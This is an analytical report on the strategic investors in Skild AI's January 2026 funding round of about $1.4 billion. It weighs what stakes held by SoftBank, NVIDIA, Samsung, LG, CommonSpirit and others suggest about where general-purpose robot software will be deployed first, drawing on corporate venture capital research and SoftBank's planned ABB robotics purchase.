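# Strategic investors in Skild AI's January 2026 funding round and where they expect robots to be used first

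## Skild AI and its January 2026 funding round

Skild AI is a Pittsburgh company that develops software for controlling robots. Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta left professorships at Carnegie Mellon University to found it in 2023, according to The Robot Report. Its product, the Skild Brain, is a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that engineers can adapt to control robots in many tasks. On 14 January 2026 the company announced that it had raised close to $1.4 billion. The Japanese technology group SoftBank led the investment. The other backers included the venture arms of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the business-software company Salesforce; the electronics makers Samsung and LG; Schneider Electric, which makes electrical equipment and factory controls; and the American hospital system CommonSpirit.

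Several of these backers run factories or hospitals, or sell equipment to those who do. The list of investors may therefore be a clue to where robots running on general-purpose software will first do regular work, though it could be a poor one, since companies buy stakes in startups for many reasons.

### What Skild sells

Skild supplies software and lets other companies make the robots, as Reuters explained in *SoftBank, Nvidia looking to invest in Skild AI at $14 billion valuation*. That division became slightly less clear in April, when Skild AI (2026) announced that it had bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, formerly Fetch Robotics, a maker of wheeled warehouse robots. Pathak told Wessling (2026), in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*, that he wanted Fetch for its people, who know how to deploy robots at scale.

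Most robot controllers are trained for one particular machine. In *The case for an omni-bodied robot brain* (2025), Skild AI compared this to memorizing the answers to a test, which fails as soon as something unexpected happens. Skild uses "omni-bodied" to describe software that can control four-legged robots, humanoids, tabletop arms and arms on wheels without being rebuilt for each one. A slower part of the software sets the robot's next action, such as moving to a location or grasping an object, and a faster part turns that action into joint angles and motor torques.

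Data is hard to get because there is no store of robot movements comparable to the internet text that language models learn from. Skild AI's *Announcing Series C* (2026) lists four substitutes. Two of them, simulation and internet video, are used for pre-training, the long general stage that comes before training for any particular job. In simulation, the model controls virtual robots in a physics program, and SiliconANGLE's *Robot software startup Skild AI raises $1.4B round* (2026) puts the number of virtual robot designs above 100,000. Videos of people handling objects are plentiful and varied, but they leave out forces and touch, and a human hand is not built like a robot's gripper. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), Gupta compared the roles of video and simulation to learning tennis, where nobody becomes Roger Federer by watching him and a player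 has to practice, as the model does in simulation.

Post-training, the shorter stage that prepares the model for actual jobs, uses recordings from real robots. Some come from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely while it records camera images and joint movements. These recordings match what the model has to do very closely, but they can only be collected in real time. Skild AI estimated in a footnote to *Building the general-purpose robotic brain* (2025) that everyone on earth would need years to record 100 trillion examples. The rest of the data comes from robots already working for customers, but only "where permitted", according to NVIDIA's description of Skild's training.

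The amount of new data a robot needs for a new job depends on how its model adapts. Fine-tuning trains a general model further on data from one task or site. In-context learning takes less effort because the model adapts from an example, or from its own recent experience, given as input, without changing its weights (the numbers that training sets). In the January press release, Skild AI credited in-context learning for robots that keep going after they lose a limb or jam a wheel, but that claim is about movement, not about doing a customer's job. Two days before the announcement, in *Learning by watching human videos* (2026), Skild AI described teaching new skills by fine-tuning on video plus a little under an hour of robot data. S1, the model Skild AI released in August 2026, is supposed to pick up a task from a single video. At the time of the round, each new task still required some data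 and engineering, which is easiest to justify where many machines repeat the same task all day.

Skild also expects its data supply to grow with its sales. More robots at work should produce more recordings, which should improve the model and make it easier to sell. The company calls this loop a data flywheel, and Pathak told Fortune (2026) that it is why whoever deploys first will win. If he is right, a backer with factories or warehouses can offer places for robots to work and record, as well as cash.

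### The rounds, and a disagreement about 2025

Startups usually raise money in lettered rounds, and in each round the investors agree on a valuation, a price for the whole company. Skild's January 2026 round was its Series C. The seed round figures below come from Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and the Series A figures come from Skild AI's *Announcing our $300M Series A Funding* (2024).

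| Round | Amount | Valuation | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, 2023 | $14.5 million | not given | Lightspeed and Sequoia Capital, jointly leading |
| Series A, July 2024 | $300 million | $1.5 billion | Led by Lightspeed, Coatue, SoftBank and Jeff Bezos; also Felicis, Sequoia, Menlo Ventures, General Catalyst, CRV, SV Angel, Carnegie Mellon and two Amazon funds |
| Series B, 2025 | probably $500 million | $4.5 to $4.7 billion | Led by SoftBank; also NVIDIA, Samsung, LG, Hanwha and Mirae Asset |
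| Series C, January 2026 | close to $1.4 billion | above $14 billion | Led by SoftBank; the others appear below |

Published figures for Skild AI's 2025 valuation conflict. Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank in Talks to Lead $500 Million AI Robotics Funding* (2025) gave $4 billion in January, while talks were still under way. By June the figure had risen to around $4.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia, Samsung Plan Investments in Robotics Startup Skild AI* (2025). PitchBook, a database of private deals, later recorded $500 million in funding at a $4.7 billion valuation, and Reuters used those figures in December, so the valuation is fairly secure.

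The size of the 2025 round is less certain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Skild AI Raises $1.4 Billion as Investors Chase General-Purpose Robotics* cites another database, Crunchbase, for a total of "more than $1.8 billion" raised since the founding. Subtracting the other three rounds leaves a little under $90 million for 2025, or somewhat more if the total is well above $1.8 billion. That is hard to reconcile with the June reports, in which the stakes of SoftBank, NVIDIA and Samsung alone came to $135 million. Wessling's total of nearly $1.7 billion leaves nothing for the 2025 round. The Next Web's total of over $2 billion is consistent with PitchBook's figure of $500 million for the round. PitchBook's is the best single figure available, although publicly reported stakes account for only about a quarter of it.

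Nobody disputes how fast the price rose. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) reported that the valuation had more than tripled in seven months. Against this, Skild reported about $30 million of revenue, earned within a few months of 2025. SiliconANGLE treated that as an annualized figure, while The Next Web took it as the actual takings of just under six months. On the first reading investors paid more than 450 times a year's sales, and on the second still more than 200 times. Either way, the customers Skild had in January 2026 explain very little of the price. The backers were paying mostly for uses that did not exist yet. (Sales have grown since: Popa (2026), in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*, reported $100 million in September, where "run-rate" means recent revenue scaled up to a full year.)

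### Which investors count as strategic

A strategic investor is a company that buys a stake in a startup to benefit its main business as well as to earn a financial return. It might want a supplier, a customer for its products, or an early look at a technology. When an operating company invests in startups, often through a dedicated fund such as NVIDIA's NVentures or Salesforce Ventures, this is called corporate venture capital.

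In its press release Skild sorted the January backers as follows:

- SoftBank as lead, "with participation from" NVentures, Macquarie Capital, Jeff Bezos through Bezos Expeditions, Disruptive and 1789 Capital
- earlier investors that put in more: Lightspeed, Felicis, Coatue and Sequoia Capital
- strategic investors, "including" Samsung, LG, Schneider Electric, CommonSpirit and Salesforce Ventures
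- other investors: Mirae Asset, KIC, Destiny, Alpha Square, Andra Capital, TF Capital and Palo Alto Growth Capital

The labels are a weak guide to investors' motives. SoftBank and NVIDIA are both strategic investors in the ordinary sense, because both have robotics businesses that Skild could serve. SoftBank agreed in October 2025 to buy the robotics business of the Swiss engineering group ABB for $5.4 billion, and NVIDIA sells processors and simulation software that Skild uses to train its model.

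Skild wrote that the five companies it listed as strategic investors had "come on board", but two of them, Samsung and LG's venture arm, had already joined the 2025 round. The other three, Schneider Electric, CommonSpirit and Salesforce Ventures, appear to be new. Amazon's Industrial Innovation Fund and Alexa Fund both backed Skild in 2024, but Skild named neither among its investors in January 2026. Amazon is one of the world's largest operators of warehouse robots, so anyone inferring Skild's markets from the January list alone would miss the backer with the most obvious interest in warehouses.

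Skild's press release and its blog post of the same day list different investors. The blog post leaves out Samsung and KIC and adds IQT, a firm that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. The press release includes a quotation from an IQT partner but does not list IQT as an investor. Samsung very probably did take part, since it appears twice in the press release and had reportedly agreed to buy a stake the year before. Still, because the lists differ, the presence or absence of a single name is not strong evidence of whether that investor took part.

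### Where Skild said it would start

Skild says it plans to begin with enterprise tasks and eventually reach homes. Its press release and blog post list the same six settings in which it was already deploying its technology: security and facility inspection, delivery, warehouses, manufacturing, data centers and construction. Skild's publicity also describes chores such as loading a dishwasher and making an egg, which could easily give the impression that homes come first.

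Neither list includes hospitals, although a hospital system was among the investors. In January 2026 Skild was not claiming to have robots at work in hospitals, but they were a longer-term prospect. A week before the announcement, Pathak and Stephanie Zhan, a partner at Sequoia, predicted to Fortune that robots would spread first in industrial sites and in "semi-structured" places such as hotels and hospitals, and later in homes. Skild's 2024 funding post listed healthcare among the industries short of workers, and Arise TV's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Surges Past $14 Billion Valuation* listed hospitals among the possible applications.

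Gupta gave The Next Web a fuller sequence in August 2026, with factories and warehouses first, then public spaces such as airports and shopping malls, and homes last. He chose this order partly because of hardware, as he does not consider humanoid robots ready for deployment. The sequence ranks kinds of place by difficulty and does not commit Skild to an industry. Pathak told Wessling that month that the company was not concentrating on any one task or sector.

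"Deploying" is also used loosely in robotics. A pilot is a trial at a customer's site, before anyone relies on the robots for regular work. Strictly, robots are deployed only once they are doing that regular work. Skild did not say which of its six settings had got past the pilot stage. On a production line, the robot has to keep to the cycle time, the time one station has to finish its step, and somebody has to connect it to the surrounding machines and software. That job often falls to a systems integrator, a firm that installs robots. A person who spoke to Reuters said SoftBank was impressed by Skild's technology in pilots, which is encouraging but does not show that the robots were doing regular work.

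A list of investors offers some evidence of where robots will be used first, but it can be misleading. A manufacturer or a hospital chain knows its own labor problems better than a venture fund does, and it can open its buildings to the startup it has backed. But in June 2025 Bloomberg Law presented the Samsung and NVIDIA stakes as a move into consumer robotics, which could have been read as a forecast that homes would come first, and Skild earned its first revenue from businesses. CommonSpirit also backed Skild, yet its own line of work is missing from Skild's list of places to start.

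## What the stakes disclose and what research says about corporate investors

Skild AI did not disclose how much any single backer invested in January 2026. The best figures for its corporate investors come from the 2025 round, nearly all from one article. On 12 June 2025, Bloomberg Law reported that NVIDIA was putting in $25 million and Samsung $10 million, citing unnamed people who knew of the plans. It also reported $100 million from SoftBank and $5 million to $10 million each from three South Korean groups: LG, the industrial company Hanwha and the financial company Mirae Asset.

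These numbers also appear in Asia Business Daily, Asianet Newsable and TrendForce's *NVIDIA, Samsung Reportedly Back Startup Skild AI in Consumer Robotics Push*. All three summarize Bloomberg, so the four articles amount to one source. Bloomberg described plans, and the final sums may have differed. Reuters later confirmed, citing PitchBook data, that NVIDIA, Samsung and LG's venture arm had taken part, but it did not break down the $500 million.

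LG's stake is better documented. Choi (2025), in *LG CNS Taps U.S. Robotics Firm to Develop Industrial AI Humanoids*, reported that LG CNS, the group's IT services company, had invested about 10 billion won ($7.29 million) through LG Technology Ventures. That amount falls within Bloomberg's range, which makes Bloomberg's other figures slightly more credible.

### How small the known stakes are

Samsung spent 37.7 trillion won ($25.6 billion) on research and development in 2025, according to The Korea Times (2026), or about $10 million every three and a half hours. NVIDIA spent about $12.9 billion on research in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. SoftBank is an investment company, so its total investments are a fairer comparison. SoftBank Group's *Fiscal 2025 in review* put those at $44.0 billion for the year to March 2026. The natural comparison for LG is the fund that bought the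 shares, which LG described as holding about 600 billion won, with plans to increase it to 1 trillion.

| Investor | Reported 2025 stake | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | $10 million | a year's research spending | 0.04% |
| NVIDIA | $25 million | a year's research spending | 0.2% |
| SoftBank | $100 million | a year's investments | 0.2% |
| LG | about $7.3 million | the venture fund before its increase | 1.7% |

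Samsung also makes much larger investments. KSL's *Samsung, affiliates commit $1 billion to KKR-backed Helix Digital AI buildout* described a September 2026 commitment to an American AI infrastructure company that was a hundred times Samsung's reported $10 million stake in Skild. Samsung could have approved a stake that small without a firm view about where robots will work.

The stake also doesn't indicate how many robots Samsung might buy for its own plants. Samsung would normally buy factory equipment out of its capital spending, which its *FY 2025 CAPEX Results* (2026) put at about 52.7 trillion won, including 47.5 trillion for chips and 2.8 trillion for displays. A company could equip a whole factory with Skild-controlled robots whether or not it owned shares in Skild, and a shareholder might never order one.

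Still, a small investment can come with a serious commitment. LG CNS signed a partnership agreement with Skild on 13 June 2025 and announced it four days later, together with the $7 million investment. LG's intentions are much clearer from the agreement than from the amount invested.

### What the January documents leave out

The January press release and blog post don't give an amount for any investor. They also don't mention orders from the backers, exclusive rights, board seats or access to data from the backers' buildings. Such terms may exist, since private companies rarely publish them, but outsiders can't use them as evidence.

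The documents also contain some slightly careless drafting. A summary line in Skild AI's press release lists "Schneider" and "Schneider Electric" as if they were two investors, and the company's blog post moves the investment firms Disruptive and 1789 Capital down to the "other investors". Samsung's absence from the post could therefore plausibly be a drafting slip, though Samsung might also have asked for less publicity, or its paperwork might have been unfinished.

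One January investor published enough to work out its stake. Destiny Tech100, which Skild listed as "Destiny", is a publicly traded fund, so it has to report its holdings. Its *Supplement No. 3* (2026) shows Skild's Series C shares as 2.3% of a portfolio worth $434.0 million on 31 December 2025, or about $10 million. The fund therefore held Series C shares at least two weeks before the announcement. Samsung's reported stake from the year before was also about $10 million, so the size of a stake is a poor way to tell a strategic investor from a purely financial one.

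The amount SoftBank invested in January is unknown. Clavel (2026), in *Message from SoftBank Vision Funds CEO*, reported that SoftBank's Vision Funds, its main vehicles for backing startups, invested over $37 billion in the year to March 2026. Buying the entire Series C would have taken less than 4% of that. The round is larger relative to the funds' holdings in robotics and other "physical AI", which Clavel valued at over $8 billion across more than 20 investments.

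Samsung and LG had already invested in Skild before January, and what can be inferred from their second purchase depends on its size. If Samsung first paid $10 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, it owned about 0.22% of Skild. Each new round dilutes existing owners because the company issues more shares, so Samsung would have had to spend roughly $3 million in January to keep its 0.22%. Spending that amount would mean only that Samsung did not want its share to shrink, while spending $100 million would suggest that it had come to see Skild as more important. The public record is consistent with either amount.

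### Five motives

Chesbrough (2002), in *Making Sense of Corporate Venture Capital*, sorted corporate investments by whether their aim is strategic or financial and by how closely the startup's work connects to the investor's own operations. Intel, for example, backed startups whose products would increase demand for faster processors, even though Intel had no use for those products itself. Because a strategic investment can have such a loose connection to the investor's operations, the investor's business can be a misleading guide to where a startup's product will be used.

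For Skild's backers, a finer division is more useful. Each motive in the table implies something different about where robots will go.

| Motive | Observation that would set it apart | Where robots would go |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the product | The backer pays for robots at its own sites, out of an operating or equipment budget | The backer's own buildings |
| Sell it on | The backer signs a resale or integration agreement and offers the product to clients | The clients' buildings |
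| Sell inputs to the startup or its users | Skild, or companies using its software, buy chips, parts or services from the backer | Anywhere |
| Learn, or hedge against a technology | The backer holds small stakes in several rivals and places no order | Nowhere in particular yet |
| Earn a return | The backer makes no commercial agreement and sells when the price is right | Wherever Skild can earn most |

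The evidence that an investor wanted to learn and hedge is strongest for Samsung. According to Bloomberg's sources, Samsung saw the stake as a way to monitor Skild and its staff without committing much money. It had already invested in Physical Intelligence, a competing developer of robot software. Asianet Newsable's summary says Samsung considered some of Skild's technology inferior to competitors', and Asia Business Daily also described doubts inside the company. Samsung would probably not behave this way if it had already chosen Skild for its factories. All of this comes from the same unnamed people, but neither company had much reason to plant such an unflattering account.

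Samsung also invested to keep pace with LG, Hanwha and Mirae Asset, which has little to do with robots. If some of the Korean investors came in because the others had, their four investments are much weaker evidence than four independent judgments would be.

LG is the clearest example of an investor planning to sell Skild's technology on to other companies. The Korea Times' *LG CNS partners with Skild AI to develop humanoid solution* (2025) reported that LG CNS would combine Skild's model with its own robot-management software and other manufacturers' machines, then offer the package to clients in manufacturing, logistics and city services. LG CNS also intends to fine-tune the model with data from industrial sites. If the plan works, the first robots could be used in the warehouse of a company that has not invested in Skild.

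Even LG alone has more than one motive. LG Innotek, which makes electronic components, was exploring whether it could supply parts, according to The Investor's *Talks with Palantir, Skild AI focus on execution, physical AI strategy*. Seven LG companies, including makers of appliances, batteries, chemicals and displays, set up the venture fund that holds the shares. LG's name on an investor list could reflect any of their interests, and only the agreement with LG CNS shows which came first.

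NVIDIA has an interest in selling hardware to robot developers. TrendForce pointed out that NVIDIA gives away GR00T N1, a foundation model for humanoid robots, and argued that developers who use it are likely to buy NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA has also invested in Figure AI, which makes humanoids, and Serve Robotics, which makes delivery robots. Because it sells chips and holds stakes in several robot companies, NVIDIA gains from growth in robotics generally and does not have to predict where robots will be used first.

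Of the possible motives for investing, an intention to buy the product would reveal the most about early uses, but the January documents offer the least support for it. An order or a paid installation at a backer's own site would be good evidence, as would a backer's decision to keep paying for robots after a pilot.

It is hard to rule out that any given investor wants a financial return. Adjusted for the new shares issued, the value of a Skild share probably rose to more than two and a half times its mid-2025 level by January 2026, and strategic investors benefit from that gain as other investors do. This motive becomes visible mainly when an investor sells, and a company that sells its shares may remain a customer.

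### The other investors

Most of the remaining investors are financial, such as the venture firms from Skild's earlier rounds and Macquarie Capital, which belongs to an Australian financial group. They invested in Skild as a whole and would be equally happy if the first profitable robots worked in warehouses, on building sites or in hotels. Destiny Tech100's filing describes Skild as aiming to supply intelligence to the entire robot industry, without mentioning where the robots would be used.

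Hanwha appears in neither January list, but it may still hold its earlier stake, since an investor that doesn't join a new round keeps the shares it already has.

IQT, which the CIA set up in 1999 to bring private companies' technology to the public sector, is harder to classify. Rita Waite, a partner there, said in Skild's press release that intelligence for the physical world has "long-term strategic national importance". In the terms used above, IQT is closest to buying the product, but on behalf of government agencies. Security and facility inspection, where Skild was already working, would be a natural fit. However, Waite did not name a use, and an interest in national security could equally mean wanting a strong American supplier of factory robots.

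### What studies of corporate investors have found

Companies often invest in very large AI funding rounds. Cravath's *Venture Capital & Growth Equity Insights* (2026), a law firm's market review, reports that deals with corporate venture investors made up 63% of the value of all US venture deals in 2025, up from 60% the year before. For AI and machine learning, the share was 68%. These percentages count the full value of a deal even when the corporate investor supplied a tiny part of it, so they greatly overstate how much money companies put in.

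Researchers have mostly asked whether corporate backing helps the startup and whether a fit between the two businesses matters. Gompers and Lerner (2000), in *The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success*, compared corporate and independent venture investors across more than 30,000 investments. Startups with corporate backers did at least as well on outcomes such as the chance of going public, particularly when their business overlapped with the investor's. Corporate investors also tended to pay more than other investors. On that evidence, a high price doesn't show that a corporate investor knows something about demand that venture firms have missed.

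Ivanov and Xie (2010), in *Do Corporate Venture Capitalists Add Value to Start-Up Firms?*, studied what buyers paid for venture-backed companies when they went public or were taken over. Corporate backing was associated with higher valuations only when the startup had a strategic fit with the corporate parent. This is the closest the research comes to supporting the idea that a backer's line of business matters. But the measure is indirect, because a higher price might reflect orders from the parent, technical help, or just trust in a familiar name, and only orders would indicate where the product is in use.

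Corporate-backed startups may also do better because companies that know an industry well pick better startups, rather than because their backing helps. *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation* (Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian, 2014) tries to account for this by matching corporate-backed companies to similar ones with independent backers and comparing changes over time. The corporate-backed companies still produced more patents, despite being younger and less profitable. The paper attributes this partly to the parent company's technical knowledge and partly to its greater patience with failure. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so some of the advantage may still come from good selection.

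Ma (2020), in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, studied why American public companies start venture programs, using programs launched between 1980 and 2006. Companies tend to start them after their own innovation has weakened. They then invest in startups with knowledge they lack, and tend to close the program once their own research recovers. The typical program lasted about four years. Gompers and Lerner had also found that programs without a clear strategic focus often closed within a few years, while focused ones were about as stable as independent venture firms.

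Ma's results fit Samsung's reported reasoning fairly well, and they give some reason to treat learning as the default explanation for a small corporate stake. They also suggest that if robots take five or six years to reach regular work in some setting, the venture program that bought the shares may have closed by then, and the people who expected to bring in the robots may have left. LG Technology Ventures, founded in 2018, has already lasted longer than the typical program.

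Corporate investors sometimes buy the startups they back. Benson and Ziedonis (2010), in *Corporate venture capital and the returns to acquiring portfolio companies*, followed 61 leading corporate investors from 1987 to 2003. One in five of the startups these investors acquired was a company they had already backed, and these purchases tended to lose money for the acquirer's shareholders. Few of Skild's backers could easily buy it at a valuation above $14 billion. An acquisition could strongly affect where robots are used first, because a new owner could steer the software toward its own factories or products.

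All these samples end by the mid-2000s, well before private rounds of over a billion dollars became common. The studies also measure companies' valuations, patents and survival, so going from a stake to where robots will be used is a further inference. Simple arithmetic shows how far that inference can reasonably go.

### How far one stake should move a forecast

The numbers in this example about CommonSpirit, the hospital system, are invented. Suppose that before seeing the investor list, someone gives Skild a 10% chance of having robots in regular hospital work within a few years, and that a hospital system is twice as likely to buy a stake in a company if such a deployment is coming than if it is not.

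In a hypothetical group of 100 companies like Skild, 10 get robots into hospitals and 90 do not. Hospital systems invest in 4 of the 10 (40%) and 18 of the 90 (20%). Of the 22 companies with a hospital investor, 4 get robots into hospitals, or about 18%. That is nearly double the 10% rate for the whole group, but most companies with a hospital investor still do not get robots into hospitals.

The 40% and 20% do not matter individually. Only their ratio does, as the same calculation in odds makes clear:

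*odds after seeing the stake = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the stake occurs when a deployment is coming than when it is not. Here the ratio is 2, so the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, which is again 18%. A ratio of 1.2 might suit a company that invests in many AI startups out of curiosity, and it would raise the chance only to about 12%. A ratio of 5 might suit a stake that came with a paid order, and it would raise the chance to 36%.

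The effect of a stake also depends on how likely a use seemed beforehand. If someone thinks factory work is 80% likely, a factory owner's stake with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises that to 89%. A familiar investor's stake can make a likely use look slightly more certain, but it cannot make an unlikely use the leading candidate without other evidence.

Several investors from the same industry can move a forecast much further than one can, provided they decided independently. Three hospital systems, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the forecast from 10% to 47%. If the second and third had invested only because the first did, the forecast would be 18%, the same as with one investor. Samsung's reported wish to keep up with its Korean rivals is a reason to treat those companies' stakes as closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

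## SoftBank and NVIDIA: robot makers, chips and simulation software

SoftBank and NVIDIA do more business in robotics than most of the companies Skild listed as strategic investors. SoftBank owns stakes in several robot makers and would like better software for their machines, while NVIDIA sells the computers and simulation programs that developers use to train robots.

### SoftBank's robot companies

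SoftBank has been in robotics for more than a decade, with mixed results. In 2014 it unveiled Pepper, a small humanoid meant to greet shoppers and keep families company, and it built about 27,000 before halting production in 2020. It also bought Boston Dynamics, which makes walking robots, and sold control to the carmaker Hyundai in 2021. By then SoftBank was spending more on machines that store and move goods.

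| Company | SoftBank's investment | What the company makes | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank Robotics | Its own subsidiary | Pepper, then cleaning and serving robots | Offices, hotels, restaurants |
| AutoStore | $2.8 billion for about 40%, in 2021 | Storage grids in which small wheeled robots fetch bins | Warehouses |
| Berkshire Grey | About $375 million for the whole company, in 2023 | Robots that pick and sort items | Warehouses, parcel carriers |
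| Agile Robots | Led a $220 million round in 2021 | Robot arms that sense force | Factories, including electronics plants |

SoftBank spent about $3.2 billion on the two warehouse companies, more than thirty times its reported 2025 stake in Skild. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) lists all four companies, along with Skild, as technology that would complement ABB's robots. SoftBank published that list three months before it led Skild's Series C. The list didn't specify a role for Skild, but few of Skild's other backers had published any plan for its software by then.

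### The agreement to buy ABB's robotics business

ABB's robotics unit sells industrial robot arms to manufacturers such as BMW. On 8 October 2025, ABB agreed to sell the unit to SoftBank for $5.375 billion. ABB had first intended to spin it off as a separate company, according to Bloomberg's *SoftBank to Buy ABB’s Robotics Arm in $5.4 Billion Deal* (2025). SoftBank expected to complete the purchase in the second half of 2026, or slightly earlier, once regulators in the European Union, China and the United States had approved it.

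The unit employs about 7,000 people. It made an operating profit of 12% of sales in 2024, but it has not been growing. Its revenue was $2.26 billion in 2022, $2.45 billion in 2023 and $2.28 billion in 2024. SoftBank Group wrote that it could "reignite" growth by investing in technologies such as AI, and praised ABB's sales channels and customer relationships.

SoftBank agreed to buy ABB's robotics business for about 2.4 times its annual revenue. Three months later, it led a round that valued Skild at more than two and a half times the price of the ABB business, though Skild had far less revenue. Skild's valuation is hard to justify unless its software ends up running on a very large number of machines, and owning ABB's business would give SoftBank many to start with.

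### How installed robots could become a sales route

Estimates put the number of ABB robots installed in customers' plants above 430,000, though SoftBank's announcement gives no count. That would be roughly 9% of the 4.7 million industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body, counted in operation worldwide in 2024.

Take a plant where an ABB arm loads metal castings into a machine. An engineer has programmed every position, so the arm works only if each casting arrives in the same place, and the plant pays someone to lay the castings out. The route from that arm to a sale for Skild would run roughly as follows:

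1. ABB, or a systems integrator that works with it, offers the plant software that can pick castings out of a jumbled bin. The plant already buys parts and service from ABB, so it doesn't have to take a chance on an unfamiliar startup.
2. The integrator adds cameras and a computer. Skild's model uses the camera images to choose the arm's next movement.
3. The computer passes that movement to the controller, the cabinet that drives the arm's motors. ABB sells an option called Externally Guided Motion that lets an outside computer correct the arm's position about every four milliseconds.
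4. Engineers fine-tune the model on these castings, or give it an example, and check that the arm is safe and keeps to the cycle time.
5. The plant pays for the software, and ABB and Skild divide the money. If the plant allows it, recordings of the arm at work go back to Skild for training.

ABB already sells AI as an add-on. Vision Systems Design's *SoftBank Acquires ABB Robotics to Boost AI-Enabled Automation* describes OmniCore EyeMotion, a program ABB launched in September 2025 that recognizes objects in images. It works with other companies' cameras on any ABB robot with an OmniCore controller. Customers who have bought EyeMotion would find Skild's software a fairly familiar kind of purchase.

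The figure of 430,000 still overstates the opportunity. Industrial robots often run for ten years or more, and many older ones have controllers that predate OmniCore. A large share of industrial robots weld or paint the same part in the same place all day, and a plant has little reason to put a general-purpose model on an arm that already does its job well. Skild probably has better prospects with new robots and with jobs that the same customers still have people do.

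Even a small share of the 430,000 robots would matter to a company of Skild's size. If 1% of them ran its software, Skild would need about $23,000 a year from each to match its September 2026 run-rate revenue of $100 million. At 5%, it would need about $4,700 from each.

SoftBank may not need to own ABB's robotics business for any of this to happen, because Skild has its own agreement with ABB Robotics. Ownership would let SoftBank tell the sales force to favor Skild, whereas an independent ABB could drop Skild for a competitor. But ownership could also hurt Skild, which wants its software on every manufacturer's robots. FANUC, KUKA and Yaskawa compete with ABB and might hesitate to use software from a company whose lead investor owns their rival.

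### China's prohibition

On 4 November 2026, SoftBank received notice that China had barred it from acquiring ABB's Chinese robotics business. The Office of the Working Mechanism for Foreign Investment Security Review issued the order, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China*, and ABB confirmed it the next day. SoftBank described the order as a ban on the purchase in China, but the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the authorities planned to block the entire sale.

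Chinese officials were reportedly concerned that data from robots could leave the country. A modern robot cell records the products on the line, the plant's layout and sometimes the people working nearby. Skild wants these recordings for its data flywheel, so the reported concern is about one of the main benefits it could hope to get from ABB's customers.

One reported proposal would separate the Chinese business so that SoftBank could buy the rest. This would be awkward because the parties would have to settle who owns the $150 million robot factory that ABB opened in Shanghai in 2022, and which company may sell ABB robots where. SoftBank would also lose access to the largest market, since China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. SoftBank did not disclose how much of the ABB unit's revenue comes from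 China.

As of 7 November, both companies were still discussing the transaction, EconoTimes reported. Neither had explained what the order meant for the worldwide sale or given a new timetable. ABB said the sale still needed regulatory clearances. China had shown in April that it would enforce such a decision, when its planning agency blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, an AI company that had already announced it was joining Meta, and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

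The ban weakens the sales route but does not close it. If SoftBank buys everything except the Chinese business, it can still offer Skild's software to ABB's customers in Europe, the Americas and the rest of Asia. If the whole sale collapses, Skild keeps its agreement with ABB, but ABB won't have an owner with a financial reason to promote Skild's software. A long delay could also affect where the software is used first, because Skild could be well established in other settings before ABB is sold.

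The Chinese ban affects whether SoftBank's plan will work, but it doesn't weaken the ABB agreement as evidence of what SoftBank expected in January. By then, SoftBank had committed more than $5 billion to factory robots and had named Skild among the companies whose technology would be used with them.

### Robots that make robots, and robots that build data centers

Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's founder and chief executive, told shareholders on 24 June 2026 that the group had begun making robots at a "physical AI plant". He promised an announcement soon but gave no details, according to AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026). He also said he thought SoftBank was the first in the world to have robots making robots at scale.

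That last claim is doubtful. FANUC has used its own robots to build robots in Japan for more than twenty years, and ABB promoted its Shanghai factory as a place where robots make robots. Son may have meant a larger scale or a newer kind of software. He did not identify the robots, the plant or whose software they ran, so his statement can't be counted as evidence of a Skild deployment.

At the same meeting, Son described gathering the best robot companies in each field to make SoftBank by far the world's leading robotics company, according to *孙正义，重磅演讲！叫板马斯克* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. He mentioned the ABB purchase as part of this plan. Son could well want one software supplier for all these specialist robot makers, and Skild's omni-bodied model would suit that role.

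SoftBank also appears to want robots that build data centers. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly plans to spin off $100B data center construction venture* (2026) summarized Wall Street Journal and Financial Times reports on a planned company called Roze, which would use robots to build AI data centers. SoftBank hoped to list Roze in the United States by the end of the year at a valuation of about $100 billion. Capacity's *SoftBank plans $100bn US IPO for AI and robotics firm Roze* (2026) noted that Roze had not shipped a product or published any revenue, and that SoftBank declined to comment.

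If Roze goes ahead as described, it could depend on the ABB deal. *SoftBank Plans Roze, a Robotics Data-Center Builder*, a summary of several outlets' reports by the aggregator Particle.news, described plans to combine ABB's robotics business with SoftBank's land and energy assets in Roze. It also reported that some people inside SoftBank doubted the timetable.

SoftBank's spending on construction robots is stronger evidence than an unconfirmed listing. The Robot Report's *Gravis Robotics raises $200M for autonomous construction* (2026) reported that SoftBank invested $200 million in Gravis Robotics, which automates construction machinery, in August 2026, twice its reported 2025 stake in Skild. The article cites data center construction as one reason construction companies may automate faster.

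Skild listed data centers and construction among the places where it was already working, so SoftBank's plans could give it business there. But SoftBank has backed a heavy-machinery specialist and has not confirmed any role for Skild in Roze. SoftBank also lost $3.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026 because it changed its plans for buying power equipment for American data centers, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026).

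SoftBank also works on factory automation with companies other than Skild and ABB. Telecompaper's *SoftBank, Yaskawa Electric trial physical AI platform using GPU cloud* describes a trial in which Yaskawa developed a system for handling flexible objects on computers rented from SoftBank, which had built the rental service with NVIDIA's support. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI training. In that trial SoftBank sold computing power to a robot maker, as NVIDIA usually does.

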